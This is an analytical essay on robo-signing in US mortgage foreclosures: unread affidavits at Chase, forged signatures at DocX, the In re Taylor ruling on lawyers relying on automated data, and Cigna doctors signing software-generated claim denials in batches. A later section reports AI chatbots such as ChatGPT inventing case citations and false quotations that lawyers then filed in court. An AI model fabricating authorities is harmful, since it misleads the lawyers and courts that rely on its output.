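Auditors from the HUD Office of Inspector General interviewed 16 Chase employees with managers or lawyers present, who sometimes "clarified" the answers. The bank took nearly four months to provide production records, which had gaps. It also refused read-only access to its servicing system, so the auditors could not look up the amounts themselves. Their report, *JPMorgan Chase Bank N.A. Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), is therefore strongest on how employees described their work.

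At Chase, employees called operations specialists prepared affidavits and supervisors signed them. The specialists looked up the payment history, principal, interest and escrow in the servicing system and entered the amounts by hand. Their production goal was 40 affidavits a day, or 12 minutes each, which is enough time to look at an account. But they sometimes found between 100 and 700 affidavits in their in-boxes, with seven days to have them completed and signed. At the target rate, 700 affidavits would take more than three working weeks. Five specialists said they completed 70 or more a day, or less than seven minutes each.

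The supervisors added little to this work. They checked that an affidavit was complete and that they had authority to sign for the loan's owner. One said that documents usually reached her open at the signature page and that she read one only if a preparer came to her with a question. In a deposition the auditors cite, the same supervisor said she was one of eight managers who together signed about 18,000 documents a month. That is roughly 107 per manager per working day, which would take about 27 hours at 15 minutes each.

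One preparer at Chase told the auditors that she went to the supervisors who would sign the "quickest" to meet the production goal and the seven-day deadline. This made sense given how Chase measured her work, but it would have undermined any supervisor who tried to be careful, because she could take her documents to a faster one.

If preparers can choose between a supervisor who reads each affidavit for 15 minutes and one who signs in 20 seconds, most of the files will go to the fast one. The careful supervisor may catch every error in the few files she receives without much reducing the total number of errors. Management never has to tell her to stop reading, and she may not notice that the preparers are avoiding her.

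Only one preparer described doing this, so it is impossible to say how common it was. The supervisors may have felt little pressure to compete on speed. One said signing was not a criterion in her performance reviews, which also means Chase gave her no credit for finding a mistake.

Chase eliminated its Quality Control Division in 2008, the year it took over the servicing of loans from EMC Mortgage and Washington Mutual. From then on, nobody independently reviewed the preparers' work. Chase said it brought the division back in July 2010, but one of the division's supervisors told the auditors that it had temporarily stopped operating again.

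First American, a contractor, prepared and signed foreclosure documents for Chase until September 2009, when Chase created its own department and hired First American's staff. The new department kept First American's procedures for everything except notarization. A notary who moved from Countrywide to Bank of America testified that his process did not change after the takeover. His training had consisted of learning where to stamp and sign. Apparently nobody in either case asked why people worked as they did, though a change of employer was an obvious time to ask.

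**Chase's defense.** In *Testimony of David Lowman* (2010), the head of Chase's home lending business told the Senate Banking Committee that employees might have signed affidavits based on reviews by other staff. He said those staff had verified the borrower's default and the amount of the debt against the company's books. Before the foreclosure began, a separate team also confirmed that the loan was past due, and it checked again two or three weeks before a sale and 72 hours before it.

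This is a better defense than pointing out that the borrowers had stopped paying. If an organization does check the facts elsewhere, an empty signature may do little damage to accuracy. But as Lowman described it, the separate team checked whether the loan was overdue and whether the bank had followed its own policies before foreclosing. That review would not necessarily catch a wrong total in an affidavit. Chase relied on the preparer to get the total right, and a person who compiles a figure is not an independent check on it. Chase also could not document the debt in most of the affidavits the auditors tested.

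### Ranking the causes

According to American Banker, David Montoya, HUD's inspector general, blamed "simple greed" when explaining why so many people took part. Greed may well explain why the banks saved money by employing too few signers, but it explains the signers' own behavior less well, because the memoranda contain no evidence that any of them earned more by signing faster.

The best-supported explanation is that the banks had too many documents for the available staff. Employees at all three banks described heavy volumes, and the Wells Fargo study shows what happened when people tried to read at those volumes. But volume does not explain everything. Manager 1 at Bank of America signed only 148 documents in November 2008, fewer than ten per working day, yet she said the process was just to sign and mentioned no exception for quiet months. Citigroup's mortgage business had the same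 problem at a slower pace. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *CitiMortgage, Inc. Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), some employees there put their load at 60 to 200 documents a day and still gave them only a cursory look for completeness. Several said they had inherited the task of signing with their positions.

**Trust that someone else had checked** comes next, because it can explain why signers skipped the review even when they had time to read. Signers at Bank of America and Chase said they relied on others to check. Signers accused of swearing falsely have an obvious reason to say this, but the two executives who testified to the Senate described the same division of labor. Trust seems to have mattered less at Wells Fargo, where several signers knew enough to object.

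**The inability to refuse** ranks third among the causes. The clearest example is the order to end the Wells Fargo study, and the Bank of America notaries who raised concerns got a similar response. One of the managers they named testified that she did not recall any such complaint. The auditors reported no comparable episode at Chase, though employees might have been reluctant to mention one in front of the bank's lawyers. This cause better explains why the practice lasted than why it began.

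**Deadlines** are very well documented, particularly in the Wells Fargo email, but they had less effect of their own. A bank with enough signers can complete a 15-minute review within 48 hours. If more affidavits arrive each day than the signers can read, a one-week deadline only lets a larger backlog build up before someone complains. The short deadlines mainly meant that any attempt to read the affidavits would show almost at once.

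**Unqualified signers** come last. Wells Fargo hired carelessly, and training might have helped people understand what they were swearing to. But Stephan, who had worked with mortgage accounts for years, didn't review properly either, and neither did the signers at Bank of America, who included vice presidents with access to the loan information.

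## Forged signatures at DocX

At DocX, a company in Alpharetta, Georgia, employees and temporary workers signed other people's names on well over a million mortgage documents between 2003 and 2009, whereas the signers at GMAC and the three banks signed their own. In its last years, DocX was a subsidiary of Lender Processing Services (LPS), whose platform GMAC used to exchange documents with its lawyers. The main official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2013), which LPS accepted as true in a deal that spared it prosecution.

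### What DocX sold

Lorraine Brown founded DocX in the 1990s and ran it until 2009. The company maintained a database of the filing rules and fees of thousands of county recorders, the offices that keep public records of land ownership. Servicers could pay to use the database or hire DocX to prepare, sign, notarize and file documents for about $5 to $15 each.

Most of the documents were lien releases, which record that a borrower has paid off a mortgage. DocX also produced assignments, which transfer a mortgage from one holder to another. Lawyers usually requested assignments during a foreclosure, and their number rose sharply in 2008 and 2009.

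Unlike the signature on an affidavit of debt, the signature on a release or an assignment mainly shows that a company, through someone with authority to act for it, has agreed to give up or transfer its rights. Servicers therefore passed resolutions naming particular DocX employees, called Authorized Signers, who could sign as the servicer's officers. One client, American Home Mortgage Servicing (AHMSI), appointed "special officers" whose only power was to execute mortgage documents, according to HousingWire's *AHMSI sues LPS and DocX over surrogate signing scandal*.

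Former employees described the work in more detail to lawyers for LPS shareholders, who sued the company. The resulting *Amended Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, filed by the City of St. Clair Shores General Employees' Retirement System, contains allegations, mostly from unnamed people. One former employee, Cheryl Thomas, had testified under oath in a separate Florida case.

According to one of the unnamed employees, each client gave signing authority to only two to four people at DocX, so signing could hold up the work even if nobody read the documents. Suppose a client has three Authorized Signers, all managers who can spare an hour a day. If each signs 350 documents in that hour without reading them, they finish 1,050. If the client sends 3,000 that day, almost two-thirds are still unsigned at the end of it, however fast the software fills in the templates.

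DocX could have asked its clients to authorize more people, but a servicer might well have questioned a request to appoint a temporary worker earning $10 an hour as a vice president.

### How surrogate signing worked

To solve this, Brown had other people write the Authorized Signers' names. In 2003, she introduced a program called "Facsimile Signature". New signers learned to imitate an Authorized Signer's handwriting and had to pass a test before they could start. DocX taped samples of the real signatures to the signing tables.

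The former employees in the shareholder complaint described the following routine. Data entry clerks copied names, amounts and property descriptions from scanned files into the documents without checking them. A clerk printed the documents and took them to a signing room, where a supervisor handed them out to 10 to 20 signers sitting at tables beside large stacks of paper. New temporary workers tried imitating several signatures, and managers assigned each worker the one they did best. A batch of 3,000 pages might need seven names, so each signer went through the whole stack adding one of them. One former signer said they listened to iPods while they worked and had no idea what they were signing.

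The best-known forged signature was Linda Green's. Green had been a shipping clerk for auto parts before she joined DocX. According to CBS News' *Mortgage paperwork mess*, she said the company made her a bank vice president because her name was short and easy to spell. Chris Pendley, one of the people who signed as Linda Green, told CBS that signers had to complete at least 350 documents an hour. He estimated that he signed 4,000 a day. At $10 an hour for an eight-hour day, he would have spent about seven seconds on each document and earned two cents for it.

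The signed pages then went to DocX's notaries, who certified that the Authorized Signer had signed in their presence. Thomas, who notarized up to a thousand documents a day, testified that a manager told her to stay out of the signing room. She sometimes knew that a surrogate had signed. Stephan also signed away from the notary at GMAC, but that could pass for a technicality because he really had signed the documents. Notarizing without seeing the signer was more serious at DocX because it removed the check that should have caught an impostor.

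Some employees questioned whether this was legal. In early 2009, Brown introduced "Surrogate Signing Forms", on which an Authorized Signer purported to delegate authority to a colleague. The U.S. Department of Justice described both these forms and those in the 2003 program as a way to placate worried staff. They gave the surrogates no authority, because the clients had not approved them. LPS agreed in the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Final Consent Judgment* that nothing on the documents indicated that a surrogate had signed.

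Managers told the signers that the clients had approved the practice, a claim a temporary worker had no way to check. Two former employees told the shareholders' lawyers that people who asked questions lost their jobs. Another said DocX fired a worker who could not copy a signature well enough.

The documents show how little anyone read them. Some went out with "Bogus Assignee" or "A Bad Bene" in place of a company name. A former manager explained that these were placeholders for fields that the software required. The unfinished documents should have stayed in a queue for exceptions. An employee who reported the problem said that Brown and another manager told him to send them anyway and worry only if they came back.

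### How many documents

The exact number is unknown, and "well over a million" is the Justice Department's estimate. DocX took in about $60 million between 2003 and 2009. If all of it had come from document fees of no more than $15, DocX would have handled at least four million documents. This is only a rough guide because some of the money came from the database, but it suggests that either many documents had genuine signatures or the estimate is low.

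Relatively few of these documents came from foreclosures. John O'Brien, who ran a land registry in Massachusetts, identified 10,567 DocX documents in his files and estimated that roughly 80 to 85 percent were mortgage discharges, the local term for lien releases. His affidavit, which appears in Williamson County's *Real Property Records Audit Report* (2013), asked the court for about $1.28 million in restitution, so he had a reason to present the damage as extensive. But his breakdown agrees with the Justice Department's statement that most of DocX's documents were lien releases. A bad release can cause trouble for a homeowner who has paid off the mortgage and later wants to sell. The assignments did more damage to the courts, which relied on many of them in foreclosure and bankruptcy cases.

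### How DocX deceived its clients and auditors

Brown told clients that trained, authorized people signed their documents under rigorous quality control. A client who looked at a finished document would find the right name, in roughly the right handwriting, above a notary's seal. DocX staff had instructions to hide how the signing worked from visiting clients. One former employee said the signers sat in an open area until visiting clients complained about them, and DocX then moved them to a room where managers closed the doors during visits. Another said the signers were moved because data entry needed the space.

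LPS's internal auditors visited in mid-2009 to assess the business's risks. Before they arrived, Brown sent them documents that falsely described the signing process. The auditors did not discover the practice on that visit, though they could have by watching the signing tables for an hour or by comparing the number of documents in one signer's name with the hours that person had worked.

The scheme began to collapse in October 2009, when a borrower wrote to LPS's outside auditors alleging forgery in his mortgage documents. The auditors passed the letter to LPS headquarters. Brown blamed two "rogue" employees, and LPS dismissed her soon afterward. In February 2010, she told an FBI agent that she had known nothing about surrogate signing until LPS contacted her about it, which she later admitted was a lie.

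The handwriting made the forgery visible to the public. Lynn Szymoniak, a lawyer and fraud investigator who was fighting her own foreclosure, noticed that the assignment of her mortgage was dated several months after the bank sued her. She then looked through the records of 10,000 mortgages online. She told CBS News that Linda Green's signature varied widely and that Green was listed as vice president of 20 banks at once. O'Brien's registry found almost 1,300 documents with Green's name in 22 handwriting styles, according to WBUR's *Robo-Signing* (2011). A judge with a single file could not have seen this, because each signature looked plausible by itself.

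### The penalties

Brown pleaded guilty on November 20, 2012, to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, and admitted that the purpose was to increase profits (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Admits Role*). In 2013, a federal judge sentenced her to the maximum prison term of five years, followed by two years of supervised release, and fined her $15,000 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*). She also agreed to plead guilty to forgery in Missouri, whose attorney general, Chris Koster, said surrogate signing "crosses the threshold into criminal activity" (National Mortgage Professional, *Former DocX President Faces Jail Time in Robo-Signing Probe*).

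LPS closed DocX in 2010. Three years later, it signed a non-prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2013) and paid $35 million ($20 million in forfeited proceeds and a $15 million penalty). In total, it paid state and federal authorities more than $160 million over DocX, well over twice DocX's revenue during the scheme. By then, LPS had also replaced about 30,000 assignments from March to October 2009, or at most 3 percent of the documents with false signatures, with properly signed and notarized ones.

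Prosecutors gave LPS credit for its cooperation, although a whistleblower had alerted the government before the company came forward. They also noted that DocX produced less than 1 percent of LPS's revenue, and that Brown and others had concealed the scheme from senior management. The Naked Capitalism blog post *Justice in America* (2012) criticized the plea papers for portraying Brown as a rogue executive whose crimes had no wider implications for LPS or the industry.

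The criticism is partly fair. LPS conceded that the DocX employees had acted within the scope of their employment, and it dismissed Brown's immediate supervisor, partly for failing to supervise her. Naked Capitalism's *Lender Processing Services Produced More Bogus Foreclosure Documents Than It ‘Fessed To* (2010) quotes a Reuters investigation that also found documents of doubtful authenticity from another LPS unit. But none of this shows that LPS's senior executives knew about the forged signatures at DocX.

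### Empty reviews and forged reviews

People used the word "robo-signing" for three different failures. The right person may sign after too little checking, or after none, which makes the review empty. In a forged review, somebody else signs, and the person named on the document may never have seen it.

| Failure | Example | What the signature is still worth | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
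| The signer checks too little | Stephan compared a few figures with GMAC's system | It offers some chance of catching a wrong figure, and the signer can answer for it | Question the signer under oath |
| The signer checks nothing | Bank of America managers looked for the sticker and signed | An authorized person approved the document and can answer for it | Question the signer, or compare output with hours worked |
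| Someone else signs | Temporary workers signed as Linda Green | Almost nothing | Compare signatures across many documents |

Cox could expose GMAC's methods because the man who signed the Bradbury affidavit could describe how he signed it. A lawyer who questioned the real Linda Green about a forged assignment might have learned only that she had never seen it.

The failures also need different remedies. If DocX had made Green sign every document herself in front of a notary, the signatures would have been genuine, but the documents would have been no more accurate. The Superior Court of New Jersey therefore banned surrogate signing in one clause of its judgment and sworn statements without personal knowledge in another.

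Unread signing apparently led to forgery at one Florida law firm. According to a former secretary's deposition, reported by Associated Press' *Witness* (2010), the office manager she had worked for signed 1,000 files a day without reviewing them and let paralegals sign her name when she got tired. If a signer contributes only a signature, letting a colleague write it can seem like a small step.

The DocX forgeries look more like a separate fraud. Brown started the imitation program in 2003, years before the surge in foreclosures. Heavy volume may still have played a part, because many homeowners were refinancing that year and each refinancing normally requires a release of the old mortgage. But testing new employees on their forgeries and sending auditors a false description of the work had to be deliberate. Stephan and the signers at the three banks also faced enormous volumes, yet they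 signed their own names.

By a rough calculation, most of DocX's labor savings came from not reading the documents rather than from having temporary workers forge the signatures. Suppose an Authorized Signer earns $25 an hour and a temporary worker $10. At 350 signatures an hour, forgery saves about four cents per signature, or $43,000 on a million documents. Having the Authorized Signer read each document for five minutes would cost about $2.08 per document, or roughly $2.1 million in total. Forgery also let DocX add signers at short notice without asking its clients.

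Forgery on this scale still required signing without reading, since a temporary worker who had to check each document could never have signed 350 an hour. It is unknown whether signing without reading came before the forgery at DocX, because neither the agreed facts nor the former employees' accounts cover how the Authorized Signers worked before March 2003.

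## Lawyers and doctors who sign what software produced

The signers at GMAC and the three banks could look up a borrower's account on a screen, though they rarely did. A lawyer who received work through one of LPS's platforms might have no access to the account and no contact at the bank. In August 2011, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided in *In re Taylor* how far such a lawyer is responsible for what she signs. Judge Fuentes (2011) blamed the problems in the case partly on "overreliance on computerized processes in a high-volume practice".

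### A $540 dispute over flood insurance

Niles and Angela Taylor filed for bankruptcy in September 2007 under Chapter 13, which lets people keep their property while they repay their debts under a court-approved plan. HSBC, which held their mortgage, believed the house was in a flood zone, so it bought flood insurance and charged them about $180 a month for it. The Taylors disagreed and kept sending their regular mortgage payment without the extra $180. The dispute eventually ended in their favor.

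HSBC recorded each of these as a partial payment, so on its books the Taylors fell further behind every month, although they were paying everything except the disputed insurance. Three months of withheld premiums came to $540. Anyone who looked only at the payment status would have seen a borrower in default and missed the reason for the shortfall, which was in the correspondence.

A bankruptcy petition triggers an automatic stay, which halts debt collection, including foreclosure. A lender can ask the court to lift the stay for good cause, such as a borrower's failure to keep paying. In January 2008, HSBC hired the Udren Firm, whose only partner was Mark Udren, to make that request.

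A different law firm, Moss Codilis, had already filed HSBC's proof of claim, the document in which a creditor states what a bankrupt borrower owes. Moss Codilis took the information from HSBC's servicing database, and no HSBC employee reviewed the claim before it was filed. The claim gave the wrong monthly payment, came with the wrong promissory note and undervalued the house by about $100,000. The courts never established whether these errors came from the database or the law firm. HSBC later corrected them.

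### What the lawyer could see

HSBC used NewTrak, an LPS system, instead of communicating directly with the firms that handled its high-volume foreclosure work. NewTrak selected a firm and generated the firm's instructions without direct human involvement. In the Taylors' case, the Udren Firm received the loan number, the couple's name and address, the payment amounts, the late fees and the amounts past due, but none of the correspondence about flood insurance. A firm could technically contact HSBC about a case, but the bank's lawyers had little encouragement to do so, and at least one at the Udren Firm believed this was not allowed.

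Lorraine Doyle, a managing attorney with 27 years of experience, filed the motion to lift the stay. Non-lawyer employees had drafted it entirely from the NewTrak data. According to the motion, the Taylors had missed their monthly payments of $1,455 from November 1, 2007, to January 15, 2008, and were $4,367 behind. That was about eight times the amount actually in dispute. The motion also claimed that they had little or no equity in the house.

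Doyle compared the motion with printouts of NewTrak screens and did not open the system herself. "In effect, she simply proofread the document," Fuentes wrote. She could not check the claim about equity even in this way, because NewTrak apparently supplied no information on it. She later admitted that the claim was part of the standard form and that she had not looked into the value of the house.

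The motion subtracted a "suspense balance" of $1,040 without explanation, which should have puzzled a careful reader. As in the Bradbury affidavit, this was probably money not yet applied to the loan. If so, the motion accusing the Taylors of not paying also included evidence of their payments.

Doyle was in a worse position than Stephan in one respect, because Stephan compared his documents with GMAC's own system, while she compared hers with a printout of a vendor's extract from HSBC's system. She could catch a typing error by her staff, but not a mistake or omission made before the data reached the firm.

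### The canceled checks

Along with the motion, the firm sent the Taylors requests for admission, which are statements that count as admitted unless the other side responds within 30 days. The firm asked them to admit that they had made no mortgage payments from November to January and had no equity in their home. The Taylors never responded.

They did respond to the motion itself in February, denying that they had missed the payments and attaching copies of six checks, four of which HSBC had already cashed. In March, they objected to the proof of claim, pointed out the incorrect monthly payment and explained the insurance dispute. These filings gave the signer evidence from outside the lender's records.

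Doyle answered the objection that same month. She did not mention the insurance and stated that all the figures in the proof of claim were accurate. But the proof of claim listed a different monthly payment from the one in her motion. She could have found the conflict without HSBC's help by comparing the two short documents.

A junior associate named Fitzgibbon represented HSBC at the first hearing, in May 2008. He eventually acknowledged that HSBC had received the November payment before the firm filed its motion. He still urged the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay, arguing that the Taylors had failed to answer the requests for admission and so had "admitted" paying nothing. The judge refused. If she had agreed, the court would have accepted as fact a statement that the firm knew was false, because the Taylors had missed a deadline.

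The judge told Fitzgibbon how she suspected the firm worked: "Somebody sends it to you that sent it from somebody else." She ordered the firm to get HSBC's accounting of the Taylors' payments. In June, Fitzgibbon reported that he had repeatedly requested it through NewTrak but still did not have it. He could not contact his firm's client directly, even to verify facts the firm had already presented to the court as true.

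Over four more hearings, the judge questioned the participants about NewTrak and how HSBC dealt with its lawyers. She found that Fitzgibbon, Doyle, Udren, the firm and HSBC had all violated Bankruptcy Rule 9011, but she fined none of them. She excused Fitzgibbon because he was inexperienced and sent Doyle to classes in professional responsibility. She ordered Udren to learn to use NewTrak and to spend a day watching his employees use it. He and Doyle also had to train the firm's lawyers in the rule and in how to escalate questions through the system.

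HSBC had to send the judge's opinion to every law firm it used in bankruptcy cases, with a letter telling the firms they could contact the bank directly. This was probably the most useful sanction, because it cost almost nothing and could remove an obstacle for lawyers who had never appeared before this judge.

### The duty of reasonable inquiry

Rule 9011 is the bankruptcy court equivalent of Rule 11, which governs papers filed in federal civil cases. A lawyer who presents a paper certifies, after an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its factual claims have evidentiary support or, if she specifically labels them that way, are likely to have it. The court judges whether she had good reason to believe the statement when she made it. She has therefore complied if she was careful but her client deceived her. If she only guessed, she has violated the rule even if the statement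 turns out to be true.

The standard is objective, so it is easier to enforce than the Maine rule in the Bradbury case, which required a judge to find bad faith.

The Udren Firm and its lawyers appealed to the federal district court, which lifted all the sanctions. The court reasoned that the Taylors' lawyer was at least as responsible for the confusion as the firm was. It also thought the bankruptcy judge seemed more concerned with sending the legal profession a message about computerized systems than with the conduct in this case. It held that Udren could not be liable because he had not signed any of the misleading papers. The United States Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, then appealed to the Third Circuit.

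The first reason had some basis. The Taylors' lawyer failed to answer the requests for admission and made inaccurate statements of her own. The bankruptcy judge sanctioned her and removed her from the case. But her mistakes did not cause the firm's false statements. Fuentes agreed with the bankruptcy judge that a lender's process has to be fair regardless of how good the borrower's lawyer is, because many borrowers have no lawyer.

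He also rejected the complaint that the bankruptcy judge had used the sanctions to send a message. She had made findings about each participant after four days of hearings, and she was free to consider how sanctions would influence other lawyers, since their main purpose is deterrence. The Third Circuit restored the sanctions against Doyle and the firm. HSBC's sanctions also stood, because the bank had not appealed and the district court had no power to lift them.

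Udren escaped personal sanctions because his only involvement was as the firm's owner. This is the least satisfying part of the decision, because he was the person best placed to change how the firm worked. The court upheld the sanctions against the firm because its system emphasized volume and speed so heavily that it led to violations. Those sanctions do affect Udren as sole owner, but the ruling sanctioned only his employee personally.

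The firm's lawyers also argued that their statements were "literally true", presumably because the Taylors had not paid the full amounts that HSBC demanded. Fuentes pointed out that several statements, including the one about equity, were false, and that even a literally true statement violates the rule if it misleads the court. Anyone reading the motion would have concluded that the Taylors had stopped paying. The judge needed to know that they were withholding a disputed insurance charge.

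### When a lawyer may rely on a client's data

The opinion does not require lawyers to investigate everything their clients tell them. Fuentes found it hard to imagine how lawyers could work under such a rule. He thought it was usually reasonable for them to rely on a client's information if it was plausible on its face and the client's own records appeared to confirm it.

Earlier decisions in the circuit listed circumstances that might excuse a limited inquiry, such as a lack of time, a need to rely on the client for the facts, or a complicated case. Fuentes treated the list as guidance and found that nothing on it excused Doyle. The case was not extremely complex, she was not under extraordinary deadline pressure, and the firm's three substantive filings totaled six pages.

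A lawyer must decide for herself what information a filing requires and make a reasonable effort to get it from the client, rather than rely only on what the client has chosen in advance to supply through an automated system. Before filing a motion based on missed payments, Doyle should at least have asked whether HSBC knew of anything that explained them. HSBC would presumably have mentioned the insurance dispute. Doyle could also see that the NewTrak file was incomplete, because it contained nothing to support her statement about equity.

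Once the Taylors produced the checks and objected to the claim, Doyle had notice that the matter was more complicated than it looked in NewTrak. She then had to go back to her client for clarification and documents, whether or not she believed the Taylors.

**Being able to check the source.** Doyle relied on a vendor's system rather than on HSBC directly. She did not know where the system's data came from, had no original documents to compare them with, and effectively could not question the bank. Fuentes wrote that she had "essentially abdicated her professional judgment to a black box". He called this "particularly problematic" but did not say whether it would have been enough by itself. A lawyer with complete and plausible data, no warning signs and no access to the client might still have a defense.

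Fuentes stressed that using databases and automated communications is not inherently unreasonable, but the rule requires more than a lawyer's "rubber-stamping of the results of an automated process".

Fuentes was also concerned that the arrangement let everyone disclaim responsibility. HSBC had handed its data to LPS, LPS apparently saw itself as a mere conduit, and the lawyers said they relied on NewTrak. GMAC and its lawyers had passed responsibility around in much the same way. Fuentes held the lawyers responsible for the result because they had certified the facts to the court.

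One objection is that this puts the burden on the people with the least control over the data. A firm that insisted on seeing HSBC's correspondence might lose work to one that didn't ask, just as a careful supervisor at Chase could lose files to a faster one. But a lender needs a lawyer's signature, so if no firm will sign without asking questions, HSBC has to answer them. This works only if most firms expect to face consequences for signing without asking.

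They had some reason to doubt it. The Taylor litigation, over a $540 dispute, took more than three and a half years from the first misleading motion to the appeal court's decision, with four hearings on sanctions and two appeals. It also depended on borrowers who fought back and a judge who wanted to know how the papers were prepared. The outcome did get attention in the legal profession. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Reliance on Client's Automated Information System May Support Rule 9011 Liability* (2011) advised bankruptcy lawyers to verify their clients' information and speak to the clients, but one firm's advice doesn't show that others changed how they worked.

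### Fines for invented citations

Lawyers who file court decisions invented by AI are a better test of personal liability. Unlike Doyle, they can check a citation themselves by looking up the case, often in minutes and for free. Judges and opposing lawyers can do the same, so these errors are easier to expose than a wrong loan balance. The first prominent sanctions came in June 2023, when a New York judge penalized two lawyers for a brief that cited cases made up by ChatGPT.

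The penalties since then have varied widely. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, concluded that the lawyer had taken no steps to verify the brief. The court had earlier considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that the existing rules were sufficient. Elrod nevertheless wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

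In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. On November 24, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases, though she had also neglected clients and committed other violations. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), a federal judge had already fined her $7,500 over the citations. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March.

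Courts have been lenient with other lawyers. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that only reminded a creditor's lawyer to be careful, although one judge wanted sanctions. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault for a brief with invented authorities but fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Such leniency is understandable, but a lawyer who signs at the last minute is the kind of signer least likely to catch an error.

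Many of the figures on this subject come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It covers court decisions that discuss AI-generated falsehoods, so it leaves out falsehoods that nobody noticed and includes cases that ended with a warning. On October 12, 2026, Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 158, or 27 percent, listed a payment of more than a dollar. The median of those payments was $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees.

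Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600, and the penalty for a bad citation is $3,000. A lawyer who cared only about money would check the brief only if leaving it unchecked carried more than a one-in-five chance of having to pay. Roughly a quarter of the lawyers in the database had to pay, so an unchecked brief would need about a three-in-four chance of landing its lawyer in the database to justify the check. Suspensions and lost clients add considerably to the incentive to check, but the fines alone are a weak one.

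The chance that a case leads to a penalty also seems to have fallen. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association in July, counted 524 US cases in 2025, of which 97 (almost 19 percent) led to monetary sanctions. In 2026 up to that point, 58 of 668 cases did (under 9 percent). Some of the newer cases were probably still awaiting a decision on sanctions, and both totals include cases involving people without lawyers, whom judges may treat more gently.

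### Have invented citations become rarer?

Courts issued far more decisions about invented citations in 2026 than in 2025, but the number seems to have peaked early in the year. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth as of November 23. At that rate, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

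These figures exaggerate the decline because Charlotin finds many decisions late. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at about 712. By November 2026, the database contained 2,334 cases, 1,390 from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. The count for those earlier years had therefore grown by about a third. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too, and the 19 percent drop from the first quarter to the third could shrink or disappear.

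The speed at which the whole database has grown avoids this problem, since it counts cases when Charlotin adds them.

| Date | Cases in the database | Added per 30 days since the previous date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | about 712 | | Bloomberg Government |
| Late May 2026 | 1,522 | about 160 | Charlotin |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | about 150 | Vaquill AI |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | about 100 | Robert |

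This measure also fell, most clearly in the autumn, although it depends on how much time Charlotin spends searching. The decline is therefore probably real, but recent. The data also lag behind current filings, because a judge may rule on a brief months after receiving it.

Even if the decline is real, sanctions may not have caused it. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools. *Commit or Abstain? (2026)* gives some reason to doubt that explanation. It found that citation errors did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so the comparison does not cover the models lawyers used later in 2026.

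The errors may also be getting harder to spot. Elrod observed that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases. A lawyer who only confirms that a case exists will miss these. Bar officials in California have proposed an explicit duty to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas has a similar proposal for people who sign filings. These rules would make the duty clearer, but Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry.

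The record so far suggests that personal liability does not reliably make people check, even when checking is easy. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026, despite widely reported sanctions. AI use was also growing quickly, so there might have been many more cases without the threat of punishment. *Who Checks the Citations? (2026)* points out that courts have increased the penalties because lighter ones did not deter people. Most people in the database represent themselves, so the threat of losing a law license does not apply to them.

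### Doctors who denied claims in batches

Cigna, a large US health insurer, had doctors sign off on decisions that software had already made. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

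The system, called PXDX, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that condition. If a treatment was not on the list, the software flagged the claim for denial. According to former employees, a company doctor then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor said.

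The figures come from internal Cigna documents, including a spreadsheet that listed how many cases each doctor had handled. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that these were denials. Three doctors accounted for about 121,000, 80,000 and 63,000 denials in two months. If the total of 300,000 covers the same two months, they signed almost nine-tenths of it. All 300,000 would take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is the full-time work of about 76 doctors for two months.

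Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could use PXDX to reject claims without examining them, but it did not provide details or answer specific questions about the numbers. The point about timing is fair, but a patient who has already been treated can still end up with the bill.

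Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, defended it more directly, saying that PXDX identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that having doctors review each one would be expensive and inefficient. A doctor who repeats the comparison may add little if the list is medically sound, but a list of diagnoses cannot reflect everything in a patient's file.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, though doctors can hardly document one without a test. An outside doctor then read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

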